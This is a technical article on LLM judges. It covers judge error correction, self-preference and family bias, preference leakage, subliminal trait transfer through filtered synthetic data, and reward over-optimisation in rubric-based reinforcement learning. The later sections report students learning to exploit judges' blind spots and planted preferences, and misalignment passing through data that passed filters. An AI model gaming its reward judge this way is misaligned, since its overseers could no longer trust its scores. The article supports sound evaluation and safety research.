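Most of the uncertainty in the example comes from not knowing the judge's error rates exactly. If the builder knew them, the margin of the simple correction would fall from ±7.5 points to ±1.4.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the oracle gap and studies it in tests of whether a failure rate is below a limit. Suppose a builder will accept a batch only if fewer than 25% of its answers are bad, and wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a worse one. If exactly 25% of a batch's answers were bad, the judge in the example would reject 27.5% of them all. With 200 human labels, the test lowers the cutoff for the judge's rejection rate to 23.6% to allow for uncertainty, which corresponds to a batch with 19.5% bad answers. If the builder knew the judge's error rates exactly, a batch with 24% bad answers would pass. With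 the 200 human labels and no judge, the limit would be 20% bad answers, so once again this judge doesn't help.

A compromise is to assume only that the error rates lie within bounds. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, look for the true rate and error rates that best explain the human labels and the judge's verdicts together. They restrict each error rate to a 75% credible interval, a range with a 75% chance of containing it given the labelled sample. For the judge in the example, that would allow a sensitivity of roughly 0.83 to 0.93 and a specificity of roughly 0.76 to 0.83.

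In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI and similar methods, roughly what adding 10% more labels would achieve. Splitting the items by the judge's confidence and setting bounds for each group reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. The limit that Dorner and colleagues proved doesn't apply to this method, because its estimates are slightly biased.

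The bounds may exclude the judge's true error rates. Shen and colleagues show that fixing the error rates at wrong values causes a bias that more data doesn't remove. When bad answers are rare, the most harmful mistake is misestimating how often the judge rejects good ones. The method suits internal decisions based on a few dozen labels, but PPI is safer for published results.

### A procedure for labelling

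1. **Fix the judge and the decision.** Settle the judge's version, its prompt and the cutoff, and treat each grade as a pass or a fail. Lee and colleagues' correction also works with more grades, but a five-point scale has 20 separate error rates to estimate.

2. **Label about 200 answers from the batch itself.** Choose them at random, and have people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The correction treats these labels as the truth, so people need to settle their disagreements first. Halving the margin takes about four times as many labels.

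3. **Consider sampling by verdict.** In the example, people could label 120 of the answers that passed and 80 of those that failed. The builder then finds the share of good answers in each group and combines the two shares with weights of 40% and 60%. This narrows the margin to ±4.4 points and shows more precisely how many of the passed answers are bad. To calculate sensitivity and specificity from this sample, each label has to count for the number of answers it represents, because the sample contains too many passes.

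4. **Calculate J and choose a method.** If the labels come from the same batch, use PPI with the best λ. If they come from an earlier batch by the same generator, use the simple correction. If the interval for J comes close to zero, use the human labels alone and find a better judge.

5. **Relabel when the answers change.** A new judge or prompt doesn't require new labels, since the builder can run the new judge on the answers that people have already labelled. A new generator, a retrained student or a different mix of topics or lengths does.

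To measure how well a judge agrees with people, rather than the share of good answers, a builder can use other models' scores to choose the sample. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 random subsets and measures how well the judge agrees with other models on each. People then label the subset where this agreement is closest to its value on the full dataset. Compared with random selection, this reduced the average error by 18.7% and the number of labels by 32.5%. The method doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate, so a builder who needs a standard confidence interval should still choose the sample at random.

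## When generator, judge and student are related

A judge's error rates can depend on which model wrote the answer, as when Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's. The risk is greatest when the judge and the writer are the same model or closely related. This is common because builders tend to use their best model for several jobs. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers for the preference pairs and later graded the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

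A judge may grade models related to it too generously, and a student may pick up traits from a related generator even when nobody can find those traits in the data.

### When a judge prefers its own answers

Self-preference means that a model rates its own text above other text that people consider equally good. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models that were better at recognising their own text favoured it more. But much of the early research used summaries and chats, which have no single correct answer. A strong model that usually picks its own summary may do so because that summary is better.

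*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using maths, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked against an answer key or with a test. Eleven open-weight models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On maths problems where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5 72B was correct 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because Qwen's answer was rarely the wrong one. Judges made this mistake less often when they wrote a long chain of reasoning before the verdict.

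Even the 86% isn't all favouritism, since a model that gets a problem wrong may miss the same mistake in anyone's answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On reading comprehension, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3% of being the better answer, and gave other models' wrong answers about 28.8%. Only the 6.5-point difference depends on who wrote the answer. Across replications of four earlier studies, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

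The remaining excess was larger in bigger judges. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters showed no excess preference for their own inferior answers. The excess was 4.9 points for the 7B model, 9.2 for the 14B and 11.9 for the 32B. Three other models voted on which answers were inferior, so these figures are less certain than those for maths.

The earlier experiment with lists of story elements suggests that writing style is a cause of self-preference, because the lists had no style for a judge to favour. Before adding any labels, Chae and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 scored its own lists 1.09 points higher than other models' lists, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. No self-preference remained after they adjusted for list quality and each judge's strictness, and left out two judges that used two neighbouring scores for at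 least 81% of their ratings.

Judges can still favor their own output when the criteria are precise. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or passing a particular code test. They divided the share of failed criteria that a judge wrongly passed in its own output by the share it wrongly passed in the output of unrelated models. On written instructions the ratio was between 0.98 and 1.47, and it was clearly above 1 for only two of twelve judges. On code it was 6 for gpt-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5.

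The ratio of 20 looks worse than it is because it compares small error rates. GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 97% of the code criteria, and its bugs are probably harder to spot than a weak model's. But Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists after they control for difficulty. The bias was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they checked one answer against a rubric, which is a reason to prefer rubrics when a judge has to grade models from its own family.

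### Preference between model families

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured whether judges favour related models' output as well as their own. Models from four open-weight families answered 194 prompts. A judge from each family then compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, but never graded its own output.

Awuni and colleagues measure a judge's bias by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Comparing how a Qwen judge treats Qwen's answers with how it treats other models' answers would confuse bias with quality. That comparison gives Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi none, but Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, and the correlation between this measure and answer quality is 0.95. In the table, a score is the percentage of comparisons won, with ties counting as half.

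| Answers from | Score from the same family's judge | Score from the other three judges | Difference | Obvious measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 6 |

All four judges favoured their own family, and all but Llama did so by similar amounts. Adding human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons to the analysis left the effect unchanged, though the two raters agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs they saw. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55% of comparisons, and counting those as ties probably hides some of the family preference.

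Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for text from their own family. On average, they gave each token of that text about twice the probability they gave tokens from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the preference by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because whatever makes text predictable to a judge might also lead the judge to rate it highly.

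### A medical test with three different answers

Newer models show the same bias, but its size depends heavily on how it is measured. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then scored the eight anonymous answers to each question from 0 to 5 and ranked them.

Rank bias is how many places higher a judge ranks its own answer than the other seven judges do. Score bias is the same comparison for scores. Win rate is the share of competing answers that the judge ranks below its own.

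| Judge | Rank bias | Score bias | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

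Qwen 3.5 122B's answers were among the weakest, and it rated them much higher than the other judges did, although its preference for its own answers looks modest when measured by win rate. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did but still ranked them near the top, probably because it scored the other models' answers even lower.

Ansari and colleagues prefer the rank bias because it compares judges on the same answer and ignores how generously each one uses the scale. But a model's rank bias is limited by how highly other judges rank its answers. They put Claude Opus 5's answers in about second place on average, so its bias could be at most about 1.0, and it was 0.97. Other judges put GPT-5.6 Sol's answers between fourth and fifth place, which left Sol far more room to rank its own answers higher. The measure therefore can't show that Opus is the less biased judge.

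Telling the judges which model wrote each answer lowered the average rank bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, so hiding the names does little to prevent the bias. The researchers hadn't finished a blind review by doctors, so the figures measure each judge only against other models, which can share its mistakes.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a student trained on the judge's own text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. They used base models because instruction-tuned ones might already have learned from another model's answers. The three generators then judged the students against each other on two sets of chat questions.

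For two generators A and B, the preference leakage score is

score = ½ × [(W(A, A) − M(A)) / M(A) + (W(B, B) − M(B)) / M(B)]

Here W(A, B) is the share of comparisons that A's student wins when B is the judge, and M(A) is the average of W(A, A) and W(A, B). If GPT-4o's student wins 62% of comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge and 38% when Gemini is, its average is 50% and the first term is (62 − 50)/50, or 24%. Gemini's student then wins 62% when Gemini is the judge and 38% when GPT-4o is, so the second term and the score are also 24%.

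| Generators that also judge | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score measures disagreement between two judges, and without human labels it can't show which is wrong. If people agreed with GPT-4o on every pair, all the bias would be Gemini's. A score near zero could mean that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are fair to each other's students, or that they favor the same style and overrate both students.

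The formula also exaggerates disagreement when one student is much weaker. If two judges give a student 55% and 45% of the wins, the score is 10%. If they give it 90% and 80%, they still disagree by 10 points, but the score is 20%, because the second term divides by the weaker student's small share of the wins.

Li and colleagues did use human labels in a separate test. They collected pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT output, such as Alpaca or Vicuna, and had GPT-4 judge them. GPT-4's error rate was 17.8 points higher on pairs where people preferred the other model's answer than on pairs where they preferred the GPT-trained model's. Asking GPT-4 to reason before judging lowered the gap to 15.6 points, and an adjustment based on a separate set of examples lowered it to 7.3. Prompting the judge and paraphrasing the answers didn't help.

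The team also tried replacing part of the training set with human-written answers or answers from many other models. Leakage fell as the share of data from the judge shrank, but they found no threshold below which it disappeared.

They ran most of their further tests on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, whose score was 23.6%:

- When the students learned from an intermediate model that had itself learned from the judge's text, the score was still 19% to 22%.
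- When the judge was a close relative of the generator, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, it was 8.9%.
- When the judge was a more distant relative, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 2.8%.
- When the generator only chose between pairs of answers, and the students trained on its choices with DPO, it was 5.2%.

The first result matters for anyone who uses public datasets, because their student can be related to a judge through a model they have never used. The last result suggests that, at least for DPO, letting the model that grades the finished student also grade the training data is less risky than letting it write that data.

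The judges couldn't identify their own students' answers better than chance, so asking a judge whether it recognises a text doesn't test for leakage. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time. Much of what it detected seems to be style. In a later test, using Qwen3 8B to rewrite the answers in a neutral style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on maths questions and higher on writing and programming.

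### Traits that pass through filtered data

A judge from another family prevents much of this favouritism, but it may not detect what the student has learned. Cloud, Le and colleagues call this problem subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, April 2026).

In the main experiment, researchers told a GPT-4.1 model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. Software discarded every output that wasn't a list of numbers in a strict format. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists and asked for its favourite animal. They repeated this with other animals and with trees. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the students named the generator's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose generator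 had no favourite.

Harmful behaviour passed to the student in the same way. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned generator gave harmful answers, even though the team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect also appeared with code and with step-by-step maths solutions. The team had kept only maths solutions that were correct and whose reasoning looked harmless.

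Cloud and colleagues tried to find the traits in the data. They asked language models to classify it, with and without labelled examples, but neither method worked reliably. They also read many examples themselves, which didn't help.

A later experiment in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) suggests why. It replaced every number in the generator's lists with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the generator had used each number. In small Pythia models, this random data still transmitted 40% to 92% of the preference. The signal was spread over thousands of lists, so a filter that reads one list at a time can't detect it. In OLMo models the share was only 5% to 36%, so the order of the numbers must also matter in some cases.

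Rewritten web text can have the same problem. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students acquired a generator's preference from faithful paraphrases. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 when it contradicted the preference. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that more complex behaviour can also transfer, including a tendency to cheat on agent tasks, though the results depended on the exact setup. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that data which passes a model's safety screen can still misalign a student.

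Detection is improving. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that identified and prevented the transfer of animal preferences without harming the student's performance on its task. Whether the method works for traits that nobody planted is still unknown.

### Whether the models have to share a base

In the experiments by Cloud and colleagues, the generator's lists of numbers affected a student only if both models started from the same base model. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano changed GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. Lists from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o each affected the other model, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint.

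They also prove that, with a shared starting point, a small enough training step on any of the generator's output can't move the student away from the generator. In a simplified version of the argument, let *d* be the small change in parameters that gave the generator its trait, and let *J* be the matrix that converts small parameter changes into changes in output. The generator's output differs from the student's by *Jd*. If training minimises the squared difference, the student's first step is a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The dot product of that step with *d* is the same multiple of |*Jd*|², which is never negative, whatever the training text is about. The guarantee doesn't cover a student with different starting weights, because its *J* is different.

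Later tests of this condition gave conflicting results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo and Qwen models on numbers generated by the other and found no transfer in either direction. Tang and colleagues found some transfer in smaller models, over thousands of training runs. The table shows the share of students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student, and the median gain in probability among those students.

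| Generator and student | Students above every control | Median gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer doesn't require a shared base model, but when the training data is numbers, it is usually far weaker without one. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the student's language got worse, which a builder would notice.

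The condition protects less in two other cases. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the generator's full probabilities for each token instead of its text, animal preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. The probabilities included those for the animals' names, and removing the names sharply reduced the effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that several different student models became more sycophantic or misaligned when trained on preference pairs that researchers had deliberately selected from an existing dataset. A filter can therefore pass on a trait just by choosing which examples to keep.

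### Choosing models and checking the student

The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different family than both the generator and the student, though the judge still has to be good. When Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five families, self-preference fell but didn't disappear, and the judges' quality contributed more to the improvement than their variety did.

Product names are a poor guide to how models are related. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, was built on Llama's weights and trained on DeepSeek R1's answers. It is therefore related to R1 when it judges R1's students, and to Llama models when it generates data for them. The row-by-row record that licences require should also include the base weights of each generator, judge and student, and whatever is known about the models whose outputs each was trained on. Developers often don't publish this training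 information, so some relationships will stay hidden.

If a related judge is unavoidable, a builder can have an unrelated judge grade the same few hundred answers and check whether the related student does worse relative to other models. Human labels can then show which judge is wrong. If the related judge passes 30% of a related model's bad answers and 16% of another model's, the builder needs about 140 human-labeled bad answers from each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

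Builders can reduce the risk of passing on hidden traits by choosing a generator that doesn't share the student's base model and testing that generator for unwanted behaviour before it writes any data. The student also needs to be tested against a control trained in the same way on another generator's data. The student's tests have to cover more than the trait the builder is worried about, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that similar traits rose along with the generator's own, often by more. The tests should also include prompts that resemble the training data, because a student can behave well on standard tests but badly in contexts like those it was trained on.

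## What happens when a model is trained to please the judge

A judge that badly overrates a few answers can still estimate the average quality of a batch well, because a few bad grades hardly move an average and a builder with human labels can subtract the judge's typical error. The same grades do much more damage when the builder uses them to choose answers or train a student model, because both processes favour whatever the judge overrates. Researchers call it over-optimisation or reward hacking when the judge's score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

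### How picking the best answer finds the judge's mistakes

Suppose the true quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score is the true quality plus a random error with the same spread. Given two random answers, this judge scores the better one higher 75% of the time. The builder generates *n* answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

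*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the real share of the winner's lead, on average, as the variance of the quality divided by the combined variance of the quality and the error. If quality and error vary equally, half of the lead is error.

Now suppose the judge also has a blind spot. One answer in a hundred has some feature that makes the judge score it above every ordinary answer, even though its true quality is −1.

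| Answers per prompt | Winner's score, random error only | Winner's quality, random error only | Winners from the blind spot | Winner's quality with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% | −0.01 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 4% | 0.66 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 15% | 0.91 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 47% | 0.40 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 92% | −0.77 |

If the judge's errors are only random, quality keeps rising as more answers are sampled, though the judge increasingly overstates the gain. When the judge also has the blind spot, quality peaks at around 16 answers, and at 256 the answer it scores highest is worse than one picked at random. A builder who tested the judge on 200 random answers would have seen about two of those overrated because of the blind spot, too few to cause alarm.

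Builders run into the same problem when they keep pipeline changes that raise the judge's score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a model one point worse, when the measurement has a random error of about one point. The change looks like an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases the measurement is too high by 1.53 points on average. Measuring an accepted change again on new prompts exposes random errors like this one, but not a blind spot in the judge.

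### Filtering, picking and training

Filtering a dataset once puts the least pressure on a judge, because the text already exists and doesn't change in response to the grades. If the builder in the example keeps the half of the answers that the judge grades highest, the share that falls in the judge's blind spot rises from 1% to 2%. If they keep the top tenth, it rises to 10%.

Picking the best of many answers is riskier. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested this on coding problems, with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge and hidden unit tests. As the number of candidates increased from 1 to 16, the share of chosen programs that the judge passed rose from about 47% to 88%, but the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

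A judge whose scores correlate well with people's ratings won't necessarily pick the best answers either. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with true quality, but picking answers by those scores captured only 21% of the gain from perfect picking. Much of a correlation like this can come from some prompts getting better answers than others, which doesn't help the judge choose between answers to the same prompt. The judge also gave tied scores in about 67% of comparisons. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges that could tell a correct record of an agent's work from one flawed version did worse when they had to find it among four to seven.

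Reinforcement learning is the hardest test of a judge, because it changes the answers being judged. If the judge overrates a certain kind of answer, training makes that kind more likely, and the next batch contains more of them. The student can end up writing answers that the original model would almost never have produced. Researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far the student has moved from the original model. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. Picking the best of *n* answers gives a divergence of only ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

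### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues ran the best-known controlled study of over-optimisation. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which reads an answer and returns a score, in place of human labellers. It labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and graded the results with the large one.

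The large model's score rose and then fell, both with best-of-*n* picking and with reinforcement learning. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the score followed *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* and *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning, where α describes the early gain and β describes how fast the reward model's mistakes reduce that gain. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β). The team found the best-of-*n* formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

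Larger reward models and more training data gave higher peaks. Normally distributed random error can't make quality fall, as the example shows, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any that the reward model had learned from. Because another model stood in for people, the experiment couldn't capture mistakes that both models shared.

Training directly on preference pairs doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted student models trained this way, with quality measured by GPT-4's verdicts.

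### Experiments with judges as rewards

In newer experiments, the reward comes from a language model that grades with a rubric. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plans. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained smaller Qwen models on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. All three teams also tracked a measure that was not part of the reward. In the table, HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors.

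| Task | Independent measure | What happened while the training judge's score rose |
|---|---|---|
| Research plans (Goel and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Stopped keeping pace near step 120 |
| Medical answers (Mahmoud and colleagues) | HealthBench | Peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450 |
| Medical answers (Yang and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score reached 72% |
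| Science answers (Yang and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600 |

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of three stronger judges on 83% of criteria when grading the original model's medical answers, and wrongly passed 10%. During training, they checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had begun to pass since the previous check. All three stronger judges rejected 39% of these new passes at first and 65% by the end, when most of the new passes were therefore GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, which agreed with the stronger judges on 92% of criteria, the share rejected stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the last check.

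Even this better judge could only grade what the rubric covered. The three stronger judges preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and far less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and under 9% was for checking facts or penalising unwanted content.

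How soon a student starts exploiting a judge's weakness varies a lot. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known preferences in a judge, such as a bonus for particular words or for self-praise. In six of eight runs, the student learned to exploit the planted preference, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. The exploitation tended to start earlier when good answers already contained the rewarded feature more often than bad ones. In one run, the student's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1 at the end.

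High agreement with a reference judge doesn't make a judge safe to train against. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained Qwen3 judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b's scores. A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason before scoring reached an alpha, a measure of agreement, of 0.88 with gpt-oss-120b. But when models were trained with this judge's scores as the reward, it gave them nearly perfect scores while gpt-oss-120b's scores for them fell sharply. Judges used as rewards have even passed answers with no content.

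### Why the training judge can't certify the result

A student model may score higher than the original model when graded by the same judge that trained it. Dietz (2026) argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that such a score is circular. Researchers validate a judge on the output of existing systems, most of which don't use judges. The judge does well, so developers use it to filter data, rank outputs and train models, often with real benefits. But the new systems produce output that the judge rates highly, and the old validation doesn't cover them. Dietz, who works on search, compares this to defining the relevant pages as the top 20 results from one search method and then finding that the method is perfect.

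A second judge can do the final test, but how much this helps depends on how far it shares the first judge's errors. In the example without the blind spot, the answer that the first judge scores highest out of 64 has a quality of 1.66, but the judge gives it 3.31. A second judge with independent errors would give it 1.66 on average. If the two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second would give it 2.49, which still overstates the gain by 50%.

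Real judges share errors, which is also why panels of judges add so little. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed about seven times as many answers as gpt-oss-120b, but its errors were of the same kinds and in almost the same proportions. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, some student models learned to get high scores from gpt-oss-120b without writing better answers, and they also got high scores from GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training.

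Still, held-out judges' scores fell when training went wrong in the experiments by Goel and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues. A falling score from a held-out judge is therefore good evidence that training has gone wrong, but a rising score is much weaker evidence that the student has improved.

Dietz also points out that a second judge, a panel or a set of hidden labels loses its independence once developers build it into the system. This happens to a small extent as soon as a builder uses the held-out judge to decide when to stop training. Goel and colleagues chose the model from step 100 with the help of Claude's scores, though choosing among a few saved models exerts far weaker pressure than training on the scores. They also had 25 experts spend 225 hours comparing plans for 100 research goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time, but found them less feasible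 and less clear about how to carry them out.

Human labels can therefore provide an independent check if they cover the new model's answers and nobody has trained on them. Labels for an older model's answers, like an old validation of the judge, don't cover what the new model writes, so Dietz asks for fresh human judgments in every development cycle.

### Which remedies have worked

Tone doesn't affect a verifier's result, so a verifier is the best source of reward where one exists, provided its tests are strict enough. Verified results can also improve a judge. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to write rubrics that separated successful attempts from failed ones. After training on its own grades, the model had a success rate of 74.8%, compared with 72.3% without the rubric training and 73.1% with Kimi as an outside judge.

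**Better judges and reference answers.** Replacing GPT-4o-mini with gpt-oss-120b as the judge made the largest difference in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, but a better judge usually costs more. Yang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for periodic checks because it costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. A cheaper option is to have the judge commit to its own solution first. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* found that this cut the gap between an 8-billion-parameter judge's pass rate and the test results from 38 to 23 points with 16 candidates. It made the 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. Supplying a reference answer improved Goel and colleagues' research plans only slightly.

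**Changing the rubric during training.** Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick worked every time. Late in training, the 8-billion-parameter student's average score from the independent judge was 2 points higher on medicine and 7 points higher on science with half the criteria dropped than with all of them kept. Its science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when all the criteria were kept. Rewriting the rubric as the student changes may work better. In *EvoRubric* (2026), evolving rubrics gave a HealthBench score of 45.1, compared with 38.9 for fixed rubrics written by a model and 41.8 for those written by experts. *RARE* (2026) trained copies of the same student for 20 more steps on either an old or an updated rubric, and the copies trained on the updated one did better on all three kinds of video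 script.

**Retraining the judge.** Labelling the student's latest answers and retraining the judge on them can correct scoring errors that the student has learned to exploit. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the training into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add β*d* ln *k* to the final score, but they didn't test this. Singh and colleagues found that a judge trained on older models' answers and then on newer ones balanced performance across the two better than a judge trained on either alone. However, those answers came from ordinary models, not from students trained to please the judge.

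**Limits on how far the student moves.** Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the true gain can't exceed

σ√(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))

Here σ is the spread of true quality, *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, and *p* is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once *K* passes the logarithm, increasing it further can't raise this ceiling. Even if *p* is 1, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only 9%.

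A penalty on the KL divergence, the usual way to limit how far a model moves from its starting point, has a poor record. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect on true quality as stopping early. Liu and colleagues found that it didn't prevent reward hacking, and in Goel and colleagues' work, plans met 29.7% of criteria without the penalty and 23.3% with it. There is better evidence for stopping training when a held-out judge's score starts to fall.

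Human audits are the only check here that can catch mistakes all the judges share. People are too slow to grade answers at every training step, so it makes sense to have them compare a random sample of answers from the original model, the chosen version and a later version. If the judge prefers the later version and people don't, training went on too long.

### Warning signs in training logs

The training judge's score is the least useful line in the log. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with GPT-4o-mini, it peaked at or just before the final check, long after quality had stopped improving. These signs are more informative:

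- **The answers become alike.** Entropy, which measures how spread out the student's next-token probabilities are, drops. Yang and colleagues saw repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer ran into the length limit.
- **Too many answers get full marks.** In *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers did so for 41.2% of prompts late in training, leaving the rubric nothing to distinguish them by. When a judge regraded suspicious answers and had to quote the text that met each criterion, their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.
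- **Scores move to the extremes.** *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of scores at 0 or above 0.99 jumped one round of training before performance collapsed.
- **The student stops absorbing the rubric.** Mahmoud and colleagues have the student write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are without it. The gap shrinks while the student is learning. In every run it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three stronger judges' score peaked, and measuring it requires no other judge.

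A model's score on held-out prompts can fall during training without a clear sign in output length or KL divergence. In *Autorubric* (2026), the score fell from 0.795 at step 25 to 0.629 at step 45. Entropy also declined, but length fluctuated and KL divergence stayed within bounds.

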